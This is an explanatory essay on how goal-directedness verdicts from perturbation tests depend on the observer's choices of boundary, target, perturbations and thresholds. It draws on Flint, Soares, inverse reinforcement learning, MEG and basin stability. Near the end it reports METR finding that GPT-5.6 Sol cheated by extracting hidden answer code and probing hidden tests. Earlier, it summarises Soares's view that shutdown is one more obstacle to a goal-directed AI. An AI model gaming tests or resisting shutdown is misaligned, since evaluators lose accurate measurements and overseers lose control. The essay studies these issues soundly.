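# How verdicts of goal-directedness from perturbation tests depend on the observer

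## The perturbation test and the choices it leaves to the observer

Engineers, biologists and, more recently, AI researchers call a system goal-directed if its behaviour tends to bring about a particular end state. In a perturbation test, an observer checks for this by disturbing the system and seeing whether it still reaches the same end state. The disturbance is called a perturbation, and the answer (yes, no, or some degree in between) is the verdict. Perturbation tests are appealing because an observer can run one on an amoeba, a torpedo or a language model without any theory of what goes on inside it. But the observer must make several decisions before the test can start, and different decisions can produce different verdicts about the same system.

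A living room's thermostat is set to 20 degrees in winter. Someone opens the window, and the room cools to 16. The thermostat switches the heating on, someone closes the window, and forty minutes later the thermometer reads about 20 again. Opening the window was the perturbation, and the room recovered from it. But the temperature is unlikely to be exactly 20, so the observer has to choose which readings count as recovery, such as 19.5 to 20.5. Those readings are the target set, the end states that the observer counts as reaching the goal.

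The observer also has to say what recovered. A thermostat can't heat a room by itself. The system that returned to 20 degrees included the thermostat, a boiler, radiators and the air in the room. It is debatable whether it also included the person who closed the window, since the boiler might not have been able to reheat the room with the window open. The boundary is the line that assigns each of these things either to the system or to its environment.

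### Flint's optimizing systems and Soares's wanting

*The ground of optimization* (Alex Flint, 2020) defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move into a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set of starting configurations, even when something perturbs it on the way. The larger set is called the basin of attraction. A ball that starts anywhere in a valley rolls to the bottom, so the valley is the ball's basin. The definition also covers thermostats, trees and building crews. If someone removes a few walls from a house overnight, a crew building it from a blueprint puts them back in the morning.

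Flint's main example is a short program that computes the square root of two. It uses the function $f(x) = (x^2-2)^2$, which is zero when $x$ is $\sqrt{2}$ and positive nearby. The program holds a current estimate $x$, computes the slope of $f$ there, and moves the estimate a little way downhill:

$$x \leftarrow x - 0.001 \cdot 4x(x^2-2)$$

From a first guess of 1.0 the slope is −4, so the next estimate is 1.004. The program repeats the step until the slope is almost zero, which takes about 1,300 rounds and gives an estimate of about 1.41421356. Suppose someone pauses the program halfway with a debugger and overwrites the estimate with 10. In most software, changing a variable in the middle of a calculation has no effect, crashes the program or gives a wrong answer. Here the next two steps take the estimate from 10 to 6.08 and then to about 5.2, and the program still ends up at $\sqrt{2}$.

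Flint gives the starting configurations as every floating-point number that the variable can hold, but the basin of the printed code is smaller. If an observer overwrites the estimate with −3, the program settles on $-\sqrt{2}$, because both roots have the same square. If the new value is 0, the program stops at once, because the slope there is zero. If it is 30, the next estimates are roughly −78 and 1,800, and they grow until the computer can no longer represent them. The same happens for any value more than about 22.4 from zero. These cases do not refute the definition, which requires a broad basin but not an unlimited one. However, an observer who overwrote the estimate only with modest positive numbers would not discover them.

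The word "small" matters in the definition too. Daniel Filan, another AI researcher, had objected to earlier definitions of optimization because they would count a bottle cap as an optimizer, since it keeps the water in the bottle. Flint replies that the starting and target configurations in this case are the same set, those with the water inside. The system therefore doesn't move towards a target, and a water molecule placed outside the bottle does not go back in. Beyond that minimum, Flint treats optimization as a matter of degree. A ball in a valley returns to the bottom after a push. If a robot is assigned to get it there, the ball also recovers when someone builds a barrier across the slope.

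Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI, gives a very similar definition for AI systems in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023). He says that an AI "wants" an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it causes that outcome from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle. A chess program that wins whatever its opponent plays wants checkmate in this sense. An ordinary blender does not want to blend apples, but one that spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in would. Soares makes no claim about internal states, and the definition does not require the AI to feel desire. He cares about this kind of wanting because long tasks in the real world keep running into surprises, so a system that completes them reliably must return to its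 target after each one. He adds that an attempt to shut the system down would be one more obstacle.

Behavioural definitions of purpose go back to *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), which called behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics* describes the essay as central to the founding of cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things.

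Flint and Soares draw the line around the system differently. Flint insists on treating the whole physical arrangement as the system, such as the computer and its estimate or the builders and the house, and declines to say which part does the optimizing. Soares separates an AI from a world full of obstacles. Both rely on adjectives. Flint calls the basin "broad" and the target "small", and Soares describes the variety of starting points and obstacles as "wide". To run the test on an actual system, somebody has to replace those adjectives with particular sets and numbers.

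### The test as a procedure

The letters below are a shorthand introduced here, and neither Flint nor Soares uses them. The observer supplies five inputs:

1. a boundary $B$, which says what belongs to the system and what belongs to its environment;
2. a target set $T$, the end states that count as success;
3. a perturbation distribution $P$, which lists the perturbations and gives each one a probability;
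4. a time limit $h$, the moment at which the observer looks at the result;
5. a pass mark $\theta$, a number between 0 and 1.

The observer then starts the system, picks a perturbation at random according to $P$, applies it, waits until $h$ and checks whether the system is in $T$. Many repetitions give an estimate of the score:

$$R = \Pr(\text{state at time } h \text{ lies in } T), \quad \text{with the perturbation drawn from } P$$

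The verdict is yes if $R \ge \theta$ and $T$ is small relative to the set of starting states. An observer who wants a graded verdict can report $R$ and omit $\theta$.

Here is the living room again, with invented numbers. $B$ encloses the thermostat, the boiler, the radiators and the air in the room. $T$ is 19.5 to 20.5 degrees and $h$ is two hours. $P$ gives probability 0.7 to a window open for five minutes, 0.2 to a window open for an hour, and 0.1 to somebody cutting the power to the boiler. Suppose the room always recovers from the short opening, recovers from the long one three times in four, and never recovers from the power cut. Then

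$$R = 0.7 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.75 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.85$$

The verdict is yes with a pass mark of 0.8 and no with a pass mark of 0.9. If the room might start anywhere between 5 and 30 degrees, the target covers one degree out of twenty-five, which most people would call small.

For the square-root program, let $T$ be the estimates within a millionth of $\sqrt{2}$, let $h$ be 5,000 steps, and let the perturbation overwrite the estimate with a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 15. Then $R$ is 1, to many decimal places. If the range is −15 to 15 instead, $R$ is one half, because negative values lead to the negative root (an observer who also counted $-\sqrt{2}$ as success would get 1 again). The time limit also matters, since an undisturbed run from 1.0 has only reached about 1.29 after 100 steps, and an observer who looked then would record a failure. But $h$ can't be unlimited, because,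 as Flint concedes, every real system eventually decays, including the house and its heating. Flint suggests as one remedy that the definition hold only up to a stated time.

$P$ covers perturbations during a run as well as changes made before it begins. A review posted beneath Flint's essay argues that the phrase "despite perturbations" is redundant, because a system pushed to another point in its basin carries on from there. This is true of the square-root program, where overwriting the estimate with 10 halfway through is the same as starting from 10. It is less clearly true of a window that stays open. The open window affects how the room's temperature changes from then on, so it amounts to a new starting point only for an observer who has put the window inside the boundary.

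### Earlier notations and a current test

*Cybernetics • Regulation In Biological Systems • Selection 5* (2019) reproduces a passage from W. Ross Ashby's textbook *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) that includes versions of these inputs. The passage uses one letter for the disturbances, another for the permissible states and a third for the regulator, which stands between the disturbances and the variable that matters. For a bicycle rider, that variable is mainly the angle from the vertical, and the permissible states are small deviations from it.

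*Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* (2021) contains the definition most similar to the procedure above. It makes part of Flint's definition exact inside Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. A pattern of cells is robust for a property, within a set of contexts, if the grid reaches that property from every one of those contexts. In the shorthand, the property is $T$, and the set of contexts takes the place of $P$ but has no probabilities. Since every context must succeed, the pass mark is 1. There is no time limit, and a single visit to the target is enough. A faulty heating system that swung the living room between 10 and 30 degrees would therefore count as a success, because it would repeatedly pass through 20. The paper also offers a stricter definition, under which the system must reach the target and stay there. It considers measuring the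 size of a target set by counting states or by complexity, but leaves the choice open, so "small relative to the starting states" remains a judgement wherever there is no natural unit like the degree.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, ran a test of this kind on GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI. The model saw a small maze as text and moved one square at a time towards a goal square. Most of the test's inputs are explicit. The target is the goal square. The researchers set the time limit at one and a half times the length of the shortest path, to cut off runs in which the model moved back and forth. The perturbations, made before the run, mirror the maze, rotate it by a quarter turn, transpose its rows and columns, or swap the start and goal, and they leave the maze exactly as hard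 as before. The researchers set no pass mark. They compared each maze with its altered version over repeated runs and found no statistically significant difference on any of their measures.

A different kind of change did affect the model. In one maze it needed a key to open a door on the way to the goal, and it succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the now useless key, the model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs but picked up the key in 17% of them. A score like $R$ depends only on where the run ended, so it would not reflect the detours for the key. In a third maze, with two equally short paths, the model reached the goal in 71.4% of runs when a useless key lay on one path and in 75.5% when it didn't. With a pass mark of 0.75, the model would therefore pass without the key on the path and fail with it. However, the comparison rests on only 100 pairs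 of runs, so the four-point gap could easily be due to chance.

### Three meanings of "observer-relative"

People who notice all these inputs often conclude that goal-directedness is observer-relative. "Observer-relative" can refer to at least three claims of different strength.

Observer dependence can mean that the verdict needs inputs. The perturbation test gives no score and no pass or fail until somebody supplies $B$, $T$, $P$, $h$ and $\theta$. This is true by construction, and it is a fairly modest claim, since a car's crash rating also needs a speed and a barrier.

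It can mean, more strongly, that nothing in the system fixes the inputs. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) defends a claim of this sort about agency, which it describes as a system's capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal. The paper points out that an observer can draw the boundary around a thermostat in several places and describe its goal in several ways. Even a broken thermostat that always outputs 20 degrees can be described as having the goal of setting the temperature to 20. The observer needs a further principle to separate meaningful goals from meaningless ones, and Abel and colleagues regard the choice of that principle as arbitrary. They mention one candidate, preferring whichever description best predicts or explains what the system does, but leave the comparison of such principles to later work.

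It can also mean that the verdict is mere opinion, so that when two observers disagree, there is no fact for either to be wrong about. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) deny that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively, but they do not go as far as calling the verdict mere opinion.

Observers who supply the same inputs to the test get the same verdict, so the verdict is not mere opinion. For example, two observers who overwrite the square-root program's estimate with numbers between −15 and 15, and who count only the positive root, will both get a score of one half. If one of them reports 0.9, that observer has made a mistake, and the other can find it by running the program. A third observer who draws only positive numbers and gets 1 does not contradict them, because that observer ran a different test.

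## Which end state counts as the target

An observer who doesn't know what a system is for has to guess the target set from what the system does, and very different guesses can fit the same behaviour. *The ground of optimization*, by Flint, gives a billiard table with moving balls as an example of a system that does not optimize, because moving one of the balls changes the arrangement in which they all come to rest. But if an observer waits until the balls stop and then names their exact arrangement as the target, the table appears to have hit one arrangement out of an enormous number. *Defining optimization*, a wiki page on open problems in the theory of agents, lists such "trivial optimization targets" among the difficult cases for any definition. The page doesn't present the problem as serious, but it does say that a good definition has to deal with it.

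A perturbation test rules out the crudest version of choosing the target after the fact. If the observer sets the balls rolling again and nudges one of them, they stop in a different arrangement. But the observer can also choose the target after a series of perturbed runs. Suppose the observer does 20 runs with 20 different nudges, then defines the target set $T$ as the 20 arrangements in which the balls stopped. Every run ended in $T$, so the score $R$ is 1, and 20 arrangements are a tiny fraction of the possible starting states. The procedure in the previous section would therefore classify the billiard table as goal-directed. A twenty-first run would almost certainly end outside $T$, which would show that $T$ only fits the runs used to define it.

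### Goals that fit any behaviour

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning try to work backwards from a system's behaviour to its goal. They express the goal as a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, and the behaviour as a policy, the rule (possibly random) by which the system picks an action in each situation. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), characterized all the utility functions for which a given policy is the best possible one. If $u$ lists the utility of each state, the condition is

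$$(M_\pi - M_a)(I - \gamma M_\pi)^{-1}u \ge 0 \quad \text{for every action } a$$

$M_\pi$ is a table of the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the policy, and $M_a$ is the same table for a system that always takes action $a$. $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that makes later utility count for less. The expression $(I - \gamma M_\pi)^{-1}u$ adds up the utility the system can expect from each state if it keeps to its policy. The inequality therefore requires that the system never gain by taking some other action once and then returning to its policy.

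If every entry of $u$ is zero, the left side is zero and the inequality holds for any policy. A mouse, a thermostat and a falling stone therefore all perfectly maximize a utility function that is zero everywhere. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* calls such solutions "just silly", and Ng and Russell avoid them by preferring a utility function under which the observed policy clearly beats the alternatives. This preference is sensible, but it comes from the observer, because the behaviour fits the zero function equally well.

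Ng and Russell assumed that the system acts optimally. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the choice becomes much wider without this assumption. They split behaviour into a utility function and a "planner", which turns the utility function into a policy and contains all the system's competence, biases and mistakes. A mouse that always runs to the cheese may want cheese and be good at getting it. It may also want to avoid cheese and be very bad at that, or want nothing and run to it out of habit. For every policy and every utility function, some planner connects the two, because a planner can output the observed policy whatever the utility function is.

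### Cheese, this cheese, or an end to hunger

Most observers would rule out the cheese-hating mouse at once, but Rajcic and Søgaard argue that too many sensible goals remain. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may be after that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. It may want to eat the cheese now, or be content to claim it and eat it later. If someone separated the proteins from the rest of the cheese, it isn't obvious which part the mouse would go for.

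Rajcic and Søgaard consider a goal described by a list of propositions $p_1, \dots, p_n$ and a rival goal that adds one more, $p_{n+1}$. For example, one tennis player may want to win a match, while another wants to win it in under an hour. Without precise definitions, it is hard to tell which goal a system has, and Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that such definitions would be practical outside toy examples. Replacing a proposition raises a similar difficulty. They ask whether a mouse that wanted to obtain cheese would be satisfied with cream cheese, or with the legal rights to the cheese.

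The score $R$ can't determine which end state counts as the target. If $T'$ lies inside $T$, every run that ends in $T'$ also ends in $T$, so the score for $T'$ can never be higher than the score for $T$. An observer who looked only for the highest score would keep widening the target, from 19.5–20.5 degrees to 15–25 degrees to any temperature at all. Requiring $T$ to be small favors narrower targets, but neither criterion determines how wide the target should be.

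Two targets can also coincide for a long time without one containing the other. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, Soares imagines aliens observing early humans. The humans look for good meals, warm nights and friends who admire them, which in their environment leads to many surviving descendants. The aliens could reasonably report that humans act as though they want to maximize their genetic fitness. A drought or a new predator would not change their minds, since people who find food again after a drought are moving back toward both targets. Humans later invent birth control, which shows that fitness was never the target. Soares uses the example to argue that an AI system may pursue a different target from the one its developers trained it on.

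### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

A graded measure can at least say how strongly a piece of behaviour supports one goal over another. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, proposed one called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. They count a system as goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that an observer could predict its behaviour by assuming that it optimizes that function. The definition is

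$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_U} \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_D \left(\log \pi'(D \mid \mathrm{Pa}_D) - \log \frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\right)\right]$$

$D$ is a decision, $\mathrm{Pa}_D$ is the information the system has when it decides, and $|\mathrm{dom}(D)|$ is the number of options. $\Pi_U$ is a family of model policies that pursue $U$ with every possible degree of competence. For each attainable level of expected utility, it contains the most random policy that attains exactly that level. The observer picks the member that best predicts the real policy $\pi$, scores it by the average natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what the system did, and subtracts the score for blind guessing. The result is in nats, the unit of information for natural logarithms.

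In the paper's main example, a mouse starts in the middle of a grid. The cheese lies to the left or the right with equal probability, and the mouse can tell which. It goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. Let $U$ be +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. The model policies for this goal go towards the cheese with probability

$$\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta} + e^{-\beta}}$$

where $\beta$ stands for competence. The best predictor also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, which requires $\beta = \log 2$, since $2/(2 + 0.5) = 0.8$. Its average log probability is

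$$0.8 \log 0.8 + 0.2 \log 0.2 = -0.50$$

Blind guessing between two options gives $\log 0.5 = -0.69$, so MEG is $-0.50 - (-0.69) = 0.19$ nats. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options.

MacDermott and colleagues don't calculate a score for the goal "end up on the left", but their formula covers it. Here $U$ is +1 on the left and −1 on the right, wherever the cheese is. The model policies for this goal ignore the cheese and go left with some fixed probability $q$. The real mouse goes left in 80% of the runs with cheese on the left and in 20% of the others, so it goes left half the time:

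$$0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.5$$

The average log probability of a model policy is therefore $0.5 \log q + 0.5 \log(1-q)$. Its maximum is −0.69, at $q = 0.5$. Blind guessing also scores −0.69, so the MEG is 0. A model mouse that prefers the left, with $q = 0.8$ for example, averages −0.92, which is worse than blind guessing.

MEG scores the same behaviour 0.19 for one target and 0 for another, which is more informative than knowing only that both utility functions exist. It also gives a score of 0 to the utility function that is zero everywhere, because every policy does equally well by that function and the most random of them is blind guessing.

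But the cheese and left goals score differently only because the cheese moves, which it never did for the mouse the aliens watched in Soares's example. If the cheese always lay on the left, the mouse would go left 80% of the time and both goals would score 0.19. If it lay on the left in 90% of runs, the mouse would go left 74% of the time and "end up on the left" would score about 0.12, even though the mouse would be following the same rule.

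MEG also doesn't distinguish between seeking an outcome and avoiding it. "Avoid the cheese" scores 0.19 for the 80% mouse, the same as "get the cheese", because the family of model policies includes ones that work against the goal. MacDermott and colleagues point out that an observer could fix this by making the score negative for any policy that does worse than chance.

One of their experiments bears on the problem of granularity. An agent crosses a grid of 4 by 10 squares along a cliff to reach a goal region, while a random wind sometimes blows it towards the cliff. The researchers enlarged the goal region from one square to four and measured the optimal policy for each size. MEG for the stated goal fell as the region grew, because reaching an easier goal is weaker evidence of aiming at it. They then searched for the utility function over grid positions that best predicted the behaviour,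 and its score stayed high. The optimal agent always walked to the nearest squares of the region, so it looked as if its goal was only those squares. An observer who trusted the higher score would have concluded that the agent had a narrower goal than the one its policy was optimal for.

The result also depends on which variables the utility function may refer to. If the observer allows goals about the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because it perfectly achieves the goal of doing what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would tell an observer little. They avoid the problem by letting the observer choose variables other than actions, such as positions on a grid. But if the observer leaves out the variable the system pursues, the score can be misleadingly low.

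### Small compared with what

Flint's answer to the bottle cap, described in the previous section, was that a target set must be smaller than the set of starting states. He applies the same requirement to the universe, which by the second law of thermodynamics drifts towards maximum entropy, a nearly uniform gas with no stars or galaxies. He concludes that the universe is either not an optimizing system or an extremely weak one, even though it reaches that state robustly, from practically any starting point. His reason is that a configuration of the universe picked at random would almost certainly be such a gas already, so the target set contains nearly the whole basin of attraction.

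"At random" needs a measure, a rule for how much each state counts. For example, a box holds 100 gas molecules, each in either the left or the right half. They all start on the left and spread out until the number on the left stays mostly between 40 and 60, which is the target range. An observer who counts every arrangement of individual molecules finds about $10^{30}$ arrangements, 96% of them in the target. By this measure the target is huge, and the gas is not optimizing anything. Another observer records only how many molecules are on the left. The target then covers 21 of the 101 possible numbers, about a fifth of the states, and the gas reliably moves into it from everywhere else.

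Physicists have good reason to count arrangements, because molecules that wander independently spend equal time in each one in the long run. But there is no comparable convention for the states of a mouse, a building site or a company. The size requirement rules out very large targets such as "any arrangement of atoms". It doesn't rule out the 20 arrangements of billiard balls, and it doesn't settle whether the target is any cheese or this cheese, since both targets are small.

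### A preference for simple goals

Perhaps the observer should prefer goals that have a short description. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, built this preference into a formal test of whether to call a system an agent. They call a system a device if the observer describes it by its reactions to inputs, and an agent if the observer describes it by its goal. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" is about as short as "keep the temperature close to the setting". AlphaGo's policy network, which plays the board game Go, is clearly on the agent side, because describing its reactions would mean listing millions of weights, whereas "it wants to win at Go" takes one line.

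The test gives both descriptions a probability of one half at the start and then compares how well they predict what the system does:

$$\Pr(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

$M_g$ is the probability of the observed behaviour under the agent description, averaged over all the goals on the observer's list, and $M_d$ is the corresponding average for devices. Orseau and colleagues compared the two for a triangle that moved around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Their list of goals contained only the four balloons, weighted equally. The device description allowed the triangle to react to the square in front of it and to its own last move. The values below are negative natural logarithms of $M_d$ and $M_g$, so the lower value indicates the favoured description.

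| What the triangle did | Cost as device | Cost as agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | device |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | agent |
| Took 66 steps to a balloon that was 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 | agent |
| Followed the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 | device |
| Headed for one balloon, then another; one goal allowed | 64.5 | 92.1 | device |
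| The same path; changes of goal allowed | 64.5 | 30.3 | agent |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | device, with 92% probability |

For the straight path, the difference of about 6.85 amounts to odds of roughly 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. The two rows about changing balloons describe the same path, which looks like a device's if the observer assumes a single goal but like an agent's if the observer allows the goal to change occasionally. The wall-following result also depends on which goals are listed. Orseau and colleagues admit that one might be tempted to describe the triangle as wanting to avoid walls, but that goal was not among the four, so the test never compared it with the device description on equal terms.

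For longer lists of goals they suggest a simplicity prior, which gives a goal the weight $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A 10-bit goal then starts with 32 times the weight of a 15-bit goal. This works against the accumulation of extra propositions that worries Rajcic and Søgaard. "This particular piece of cheese" needs more bits than "cheese", so it starts with less weight and can overtake "cheese" only if the mouse is seen to ignore other pieces.

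The number of bits depends on the language the observer writes the program in. In a language with a basic word for hunger, "an end to hunger" is short, while "cheese" may take a paragraph about milk and bacteria. Orseau and colleagues accept this dependence and describe their result as a subjective probability that reflects the observer's biases and background knowledge. As data accumulate, the starting weights soon stop mattering for predictions. But when two goals predict the same behaviour, no amount of that behaviour will change their relative weights, which will always depend on the observer's language.

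Armstrong and Mindermann found a more serious problem with relying on simplicity when the system's competence is unknown. Take the simplest pair of planner and utility function that fits the behaviour. Running the planner on the utility function produces the policy, and a short program can then turn the policy into a degenerate pair. For example, the utility function can give 1 to whatever the system does and 0 to anything else, with a planner that takes the largest immediate reward. The degenerate pair is therefore at most slightly longer to describe than the simplest one. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the utility function also adds very little length, so a competent mouse that loves cheese and a perversely incompetent one that hates it have descriptions of almost the same length.

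These results hold for any "reasonable" programming language, meaning one that can express the conversions in short programs. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is one symbol long. They also argue that for humans the sensible explanation is longer than the degenerate ones, because it must specify every human bias in detail, including why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They offer this as a conjecture, and it is less convincing for a mouse that chooses between two directions.

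They propose adding assumptions about what counts as roughly rational behaviour, which they call normative because no observation can supply them. Orseau and colleagues already assume that agents choose a best action with some fixed probability and otherwise err at random, which rules out systematic mistakes. The model policies in MEG serve the same purpose. An observer who uses either method will usually identify the cheese-loving mouse, but that result depends partly on an assumption about how mice make mistakes.

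### Fixing the target and separating the rivals

The trick with the billiard table worked only because the observer wrote down the target after seeing the results. If the observer must name $T$ before the first run, the trick fails, since nobody can predict where the balls will stop. This rule takes no extra effort and excludes any target tailored to the data.

Fixing the target in advance does not determine which target to name. One observer could write down "any cheese" and another "this piece of cheese", run the same test with one piece of cheese, and both report a score of 0.8. If the system reliably pursues something that neither observer thought of, both may get a low score and wrongly conclude that it pursues nothing. Fixing the target is also awkward for systems that take instructions, because their target can change during a run.

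Two observers who disagree in this way can look for a perturbation after which their two targets would lead to different behavior. If they put a second piece of cheese at the other end of the grid, a mouse that wants the original piece will still go to it. If they feed the mouse bread beforehand, a mouse that only wanted to stop being hungry will stay where it is. Removing the door from the maze in the previous section, but leaving the key, was a perturbation of this type because it separated reaching the goal square from collecting the key.

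Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider an observer who watches an agent in several environments and may change where each action leads. Each environment yields a set of inequalities like Ng and Russell's, and the observer keeps only the utility functions that satisfy all of them. One of the two causes of ambiguity they distinguish is "experimental" unidentifiability, which arises when a particular environment fails to separate two goals, as when the cheese is always on the left. An observer who can choose any environment can eliminate this ambiguity completely, with a number of experiments that grows only logarithmically. If only some environments are available, repeatedly picking the most informative one comes close to the best possible result.

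"Representational" unidentifiability remains after every experiment. Utilities of 1, 2, 3 and 4 lead to the same choices as utilities of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, because only the units and the zero point have changed. Amin and Singh regard this as harmless, and they are clearly right when the question is which target a system has. More awkwardly, no experiment excludes the utility function that is zero everywhere. An agent with that function is indifferent between all outcomes, so any behavior is consistent with it, including that of a mouse that loves cheese.

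The theorem supports perturbation tests, but only under conditions that observers rarely meet. It covers goals over a fixed list of states, so if the list does not distinguish one piece of cheese from another, no experiment can show whether the agent is after a particular piece. It assumes that the observer can rearrange the environment at will, whereas the aliens would have had to think of contraceptives and hand them out. It also assumes that the agent behaves optimally in every environment. Armstrong and Mindermann stress that if an observer is unsure about the agent's competence, testing more environments may not help, because a suitably incompetent planner can account for the behaviour in all of them.

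### Cheating runs in METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol

A recent evaluation of a language model shows how much a result can depend on what the observer counts as success. METR, which tests AI models, measures a model's 50% time horizon. This is the length of task that the model completes with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled human would need. The test consists of over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

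METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another, it included exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

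| Treatment of the cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, and all three come from the same runs. In perturbation-test terms, the target set in METR's standard method is the runs that solve the task within the rules. Counting the cheating runs as successes widens the target to every run that gets a passing result. Excluding the cheating runs keeps the narrow target but changes which runs enter the average, and it left METR with no data for several of the informative long tasks.

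METR does not consider any of the figures a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. Anything beyond 270 hours is far outside the range in which it trusts its tasks, and it believes the wording of prompts and instructions can also affect how often a model cheats. The time horizon measures task success rather than goal-directedness, and METR did not set out to test whether the model would return to the same target after a disturbance. The cheating runs don't reveal the model's target either, since copying a hidden answer is a good way both to get a high score and to finish with little work.

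## Which perturbations are tested, and how often each occurs

A self-driving car on its way to an address will usually still get there if someone moves it to another spot on the road, but probably not if someone alters the memory that holds critical parts of its code. Flint's *The ground of optimization* uses this example to show that a system can withstand some kinds of disturbance and not others. An observer who wants a single score for the car therefore has to decide how often each kind should occur in the test.

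Suppose, with invented numbers, that the car reaches the address after 98% of pushes and after 10% of memory faults. If pushes make up a share $w$ of the perturbations and memory faults make up the rest, the score is

$$R = 0.98w + 0.10(1-w)$$

With 95% pushes, $R = 0.931 + 0.005 = 0.936$. With 20% pushes, $R = 0.196 + 0.080 = 0.276$. If the pass mark is 0.8, the same car is judged goal-directed only in the first test. The verdict switches when pushes make up about 80% of the perturbations.

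Both mixes could be reasonable. Someone who rides in the car every day wants the test to match how often perturbations occur on the road, where memory faults are rare. Someone who worries about hackers wants mostly memory faults. But an observer who only asks whether the car is goal-directed has no similar basis for choosing the frequencies.

Counting the possible disturbances doesn't help us weight them. Flint measures robustness partly by the number of dimensions along which a system can recover. About a dozen numbers describe where a car is and how it is moving, while a megabyte of memory holds eight million bits. If every dimension had equal weight, almost all the perturbations would be memory faults and the car would score 0.10. The 98% for pushes is also an average over cases that could include both a ten-centimetre nudge and a drop into a lake.

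The mix of perturbations can also reverse a comparison between two systems. The robot from the first section can get the ball in the valley past a barrier, but Flint points out that a tiny change to the robot's code could make it carry the ball to the highest point instead. A ball without a robot does not have this weakness. An observer will therefore rank the ball with the robot above the lone ball if they mostly build barriers, and below it if they mostly tamper with code.

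### Average and worst cases

Physicists who study power grids have a standard version of this score, called basin stability, which Menck, Heitzig and colleagues introduced in 2013. A grid works properly when its generators run in step, and the question is whether they return to that state after a large disturbance. Klinshov, Nekorkin and Kurths (2015), in *Stability threshold approach for complex dynamical systems*, write basin stability as

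$$S_B = \int_Q \chi(x)\,\rho(x)\,dx$$

$Q$ is the set of states into which a disturbance can push the system. $\chi(x)$ is 1 if the system returns to its normal state from $x$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $\rho(x)$ is the density that weights each disturbed state. Together these define the score $R$ for disturbances that move the system once and then stop. Researchers estimate it in the same way, from many simulated runs.

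The researcher must choose $Q$ and $\rho$. *Multi-node basin stability in complex dynamical networks* (2016) warns against confusing $\rho$ with the density of states the system visits on its own, so watching an undisturbed grid would not reveal $\rho$. Researchers also choose which part of the grid to disturb. In the version that *Ambient Forcing* (2022) describes for power grids, they disturb a single node, such as one generator, and leave the others at their normal operating point, so the same grid has a separate score for each node.

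Klinshov and colleagues note that basin stability depends on a class of perturbations that someone must choose beforehand. They propose instead measuring the worst case with a "stability threshold", the size of the smallest push that can knock the system out of its basin of attraction. A bulletproof vest has a similar threshold, the maximum bullet energy it is guaranteed to stop.

Once the square-root program from the first section has settled on $\sqrt{2}$, the nearest edge of the basin is at 0, so the stability threshold is 1.41. The other edge is at about 15.87, from where the next step lands on 0. Two observers can agree on this threshold and still get different average scores. An observer who adds a random number between −10 and 10 to the estimate gets an average score of about 0.57, because 57% of the resulting values are positive. Another who adds a random number between −1 and 14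 gets a score of 1, because every resulting value is inside the basin.

The most dangerous kind of disturbance can also differ between the average case and the worst case. Klinshov and colleagues simulated a pendulum under a constant force, a simple model of a generator in a grid. The pendulum can come to rest or go on rotating, which corresponds to a generator that has fallen out of step. When the force was above about 0.15 in the model's units, the smallest push that could start the rotation was in the negative direction. Yet basin stability was higher for negative pushes than for positive ones at every force they tried, meaning that a random negative push was less likely to start the rotation.

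The gap between random and well-chosen pushes grows with the number of variables. For pushes of size $q$ slightly above the threshold $\sigma$, in a system with $N$ variables, Klinshov and colleagues estimate the probability of failure as

$$1 - S_B \sim (q-\sigma)^{(N-1)/2}$$

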